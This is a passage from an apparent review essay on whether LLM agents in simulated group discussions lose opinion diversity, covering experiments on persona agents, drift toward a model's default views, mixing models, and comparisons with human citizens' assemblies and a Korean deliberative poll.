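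People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so even this figure may not show that models are less varied than humans. Neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Twenty-five agents over ten rounds

In November 2026, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured how much variety agents lose by talking and how much they would have lost anyway. The 25 agents in each discussion have occupations rather than cultures. They are nurses, accountants, factory workers, teachers, shop owners, civil servants, social workers and retirees. Each also has an assigned opinion, from strongly against (−1) to strongly for (+1), with 12 agents on each side and one neutral. Thirteen are "firm", and their prompts include the statement that,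 like people, they give more weight to information that supports their beliefs. The other twelve are "open", and their prompts leave this out.

For ten rounds, the agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether politics should move to the left. In each run, one small open model (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B) played all the agents. In some runs, every agent read everyone else's reasoning. In others, each agent read the reasoning of about six agents, either its neighbours in a ring with a few long-distance links or mostly members of its own half of the group. In the solo runs, agents saw only their own writing. Another model, Gemma 2 9B, placed each text on the scale. Its labels were within one step of a human annotator's for 92.5% of the texts checked.

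All conditions started from the same first round, with an average variance of 0.573.

| Condition | Others each agent reads | Variance after ten rounds | Average loss | Runs with less variety than solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0 | 0.324 | 44% | – |
| Everyone reads everyone | 24 | 0.075 | 86% | 34 of 36 |
| Ring with shortcuts | 6 | 0.165 | 70% | 31 of 36 |
| Two halves | 6–7 | 0.097 | 82% | 33 of 36 |

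A variance of 0.075 is about what a group would have with 23 agents at one extreme and two neutral. The groups lost more variety than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs, but the solo agents lost some too, and without the solo runs conversation would have seemed to cause the whole loss. Nearly all of the solo loss came between the first and second rounds. Fadel and colleagues note that only the first round's prompt included an instruction to match the strength of the wording to the agent's assigned opinion, so removing that instruction may explain part of the drop.

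In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side, and in 21 of those, every agent ended at the same extreme. The two sides started equal, so agents that compromised by averaging one another's opinions would have ended near neutral. In groups, the average distance from neutral instead rose from 0.70 to 0.78, while in solo runs it fell to 0.60. Only nine runs lost more variety than their solo counterparts and still kept a sizeable minority.

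Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways of slowing the loss. In *Private Anchor*, each agent writes a private reply, and the program sets how strongly it should lean on its own view in public. In *role-grounding*, each agent starts with an observation from its character's working life and may not treat agreement as a reason. The most elaborate method, *order-balanced debate*, removes names, merges near-identical arguments and brings back arguments from a side that has almost disappeared. Each agent also answers twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and a change of opinion counts only if both answers move in the same direction. An agent that hasn't changed its opinion for two rounds has to answer a devil's advocate.

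| Method | Variance after ten rounds | Runs with more variety than without it | Average round in which variety had halved | Runs classed as ending on one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | – | 2.8 | 53 of 108 |
| Private Anchor (public replies) | 0.179 | 65 of 108 | 3.9 | 46 of 108 |
| Role-grounding | 0.187 | 74 of 108 | 3.6 | 47 of 108 |
| Order-balanced debate | 0.226 | 84 of 108 | 4.0 | 5 of 108 |

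All three delayed the loss by about one round, but none prevented it. Order-balanced debate kept the most variety and almost eliminated one-sided endings. However, the model that scores the opinions also decides which changes to accept, so the result isn't independent of how it was measured. Order-balanced debate also makes agents harder to persuade, whether the argument they hear is good or bad. The study did not score the arguments, so it can't show whether any method led to better considered opinions, or whether the agents that joined the majority had good reason to.

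It also did not separate the effect of being firm or open. Agents with cultural personas might keep their positions longer, because their prompts describe values that bear on many questions instead of one opinion. They might also change them sooner, because the model has to work out an opinion from those values.

### One model behind several personas

When one model plays every agent, its own tendencies shape the answer wherever a persona doesn't settle it, and they push all the agents in the same direction. Jang and colleagues found this in one set of debates where GPT-6-luna played six agents who all began by preferring a better school curriculum to more support for childcare. After three rounds, all six preferred childcare. Jang and colleagues also found that, on six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol's groups reached much the same position whether they began unanimous for one side, unanimous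 for the other or evenly split.

Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides during a debate, but the other speakers had little to do with this. In five of the six models, opinion was divided in nearly the same way after sealed monologues, which agents wrote alone, as after debates. Asking GPT-6-sol's agents again, with no writing in between, changed 16% of answers and left the groups close to an even split. Agents therefore seem to drift towards the model's default position as they write, whether or not others take part. The drift nearly stopped when the prompt for the first turn included one line restating the agent's position.

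If each persona ran on a different model, the tendencies might cancel out, but only if the models differed, and their values mostly don't. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave five American and five Chinese models 3,000 real requests for advice from Reddit. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, chose between actions that expressed different values from Schwartz's list of ten. The researchers counted how often each model chose each value and compared the resulting profiles. Every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00. Among 47 people born in the United States, the correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

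The contrast is somewhat exaggerated. Each person answered only about 107 questions, so chance affected the human profiles much more than those of the models, most of which answered all 15,000. Two models can also have the same overall profile and still choose differently in particular cases. But chance could hardly explain a range that wide, and the average human profile matched the models' almost perfectly (0.99). The models apparently reproduce what Americans value on average without the differences between individuals, and a Chinese developer's model does so as closely as an American developer's.

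Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models consistently put exploration and personal growth ahead of kindness and connection to others. If Abdul and Lily ran on two of these models, both might therefore lean towards Lily's side in a conversation about family.

### Whether mixing models helps

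Mixing models helps when their errors differ. When Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues replaced their three different models with three copies of one, discussion no longer produced more accurate answers than averaging their separate ones. Of the three different models, Google's was the most accurate at counting discs and forecasting football matches, and Anthropic's at judging papers. On all three tasks, the best single model beat the mixed group, but nobody could have known beforehand which model that would be.

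*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) offers the strongest evidence for mixing models on questions of value. Seven agents read a policy debate and ranked three options, each from an assigned point of view such as safety, efficiency or simplicity. Sela first ran all the agents on Mistral 7B, then each on a different small model. The published scores imply that the average vote for the most popular option fell from 5.6 out of seven to 4.5 on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. The lowest possible figure with seven voters and three options is 3.

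Some of this variety may come from the models rather than the points of view, since three agents assigned the same viewpoint, safety, behaved differently when they ran on different models. Sela also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate whether each agent's reasoning followed from its assigned values, without seeing the agent's vote. For pairs of viewpoints that ought to conflict, these ratings let the study distinguish faithful disagreement from "suspect agreement", in which two agents agree but at least one has stopped reasoning from its values. On child welfare, 21% of the pairs were in suspect agreement and another 21% agreed while both reasoned faithfully. This is one of the few attempts to measure both kinds of agreement at once.

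Mixing models adds less variety when the models are larger. In Flechtner's study, members' survey answers were initially about 9.5 apart on average in groups that combined model families, compared with 6.5 for all the agent groups and 18.8 for people. Mixing models is therefore a good way to catch mistakes but a weak substitute for including people who want different things.

Giving agents different information may do more. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) compares groups of forecasting agents that all read the same material with groups in which each agent reads a separate part of it. Both kinds of group began with similar levels of disagreement, but after one round of discussion the agents with the same material had converged much more. The agent that knew about the mother's fear likewise had something to contribute that the others could not have produced themselves.

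### The case for disagreement

Critics of the homogenization worry can argue that variance is the wrong measure. Someone who consults a group of agents may care little how many end up on each side, as long as the discussion raises considerations that a single answer would have missed. CulturePark's more varied training data supports this view, as does newer evidence from Jang and colleagues. Over three rounds, GPT-6-sol's agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. They also responded more to one another as the debate went on, with the share of turns that addressed a specific earlier point rising from 70% to 94%.

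These debates also moved towards a majority, so a group's reasons can become more varied even as its positions become less so. Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated discussion may help bring out arguments for people to consider, even though it predicts poorly what a population would decide. They had no benchmark to test whether the arguments reflect those real groups of people would make.

The agents may not need to disagree with one another to produce these reasons. An agent that speaks three times has three chances to think of something new, and the monologues matched the debates on every quality score that applied to both. A fair test would count the distinct reasons in a debate and in the same number of monologue turns, then check how many of the debate's extra reasons respond to another speaker. If Meera's objection leads Erik to a reason he never produces alone, that reason can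 be credited to their disagreement.

Agents may also give too little weight to what others tell them. Jang and colleagues showed agents an argument against their current position and varied only how its source was labelled. When it was labelled as the agent's own previous turn, between 81% and 93% switched sides, depending on the model. In every model, fewer switched when it was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label. An agent that trusts its own earlier words most can hear many reasons in a discussion without any of them changing its position.

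### What people do

In the citizens' assemblies that Flechtner used for comparison, the average distance between participants' answers fell by about 6%, from 18.8 to 17.6, while their DRI rose. The agents without personas started about a third as far apart as the humans, and the distance between them grew very slightly. Because their answers varied so little at the start, Flechtner found no homogenization during the conversation, whereas Fadel and colleagues, who assigned opposing opinions, found a great deal.

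Flechtner then gave agents value profiles based on clusters of real participants' answers, in 60 discussions on three topics. The starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, much as country labels exaggerated differences in the experiments by Chae and colleagues. The added variety did not improve the DRI. People's policy rankings and their ratings of the considerations had both moved closer together. The agents' ratings of the considerations also moved closer together, but their policy rankings stayed as far apart as before. Flechtner infers that agents adjust their reasons to fit their choices. The result would fit equally well if agents politely accepted one another's points and then ranked the policies as their profiles suggest.

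Jang and colleagues compared agents with participants in the 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. Among participants who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at first, 59.3% after studying the issue and 59.2% after a three-day discussion. The researchers created 498 agents from the first survey's records. Before discussion, the share of agents in favour of resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model. Debate shifted that share by up to 18 percentage points, and with all six models a majority of agents ended up in favour of stopping construction, the opposite of the real result. Removing the plant's name made little difference, so recall of the case alone doesn't explain the agents' conclusions.

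The human percentages stayed steady, but people may still have switched sides in both directions. The organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so there is no human rate to compare with the agents' frequent changes of side. The real participants also heard and questioned experts, whereas the agents read two short summaries.

The people in these comparisons mostly share a country, because citizens' assemblies normally recruit within one city or nation. Their participants disagree more about policy than about how to hold a discussion. Europolis comes closer to a conversation between cultures because it brought together citizens from across the European Union, but Flechtner used it only to compare the quality of the discussion, not how much participants' reasons or positions changed.
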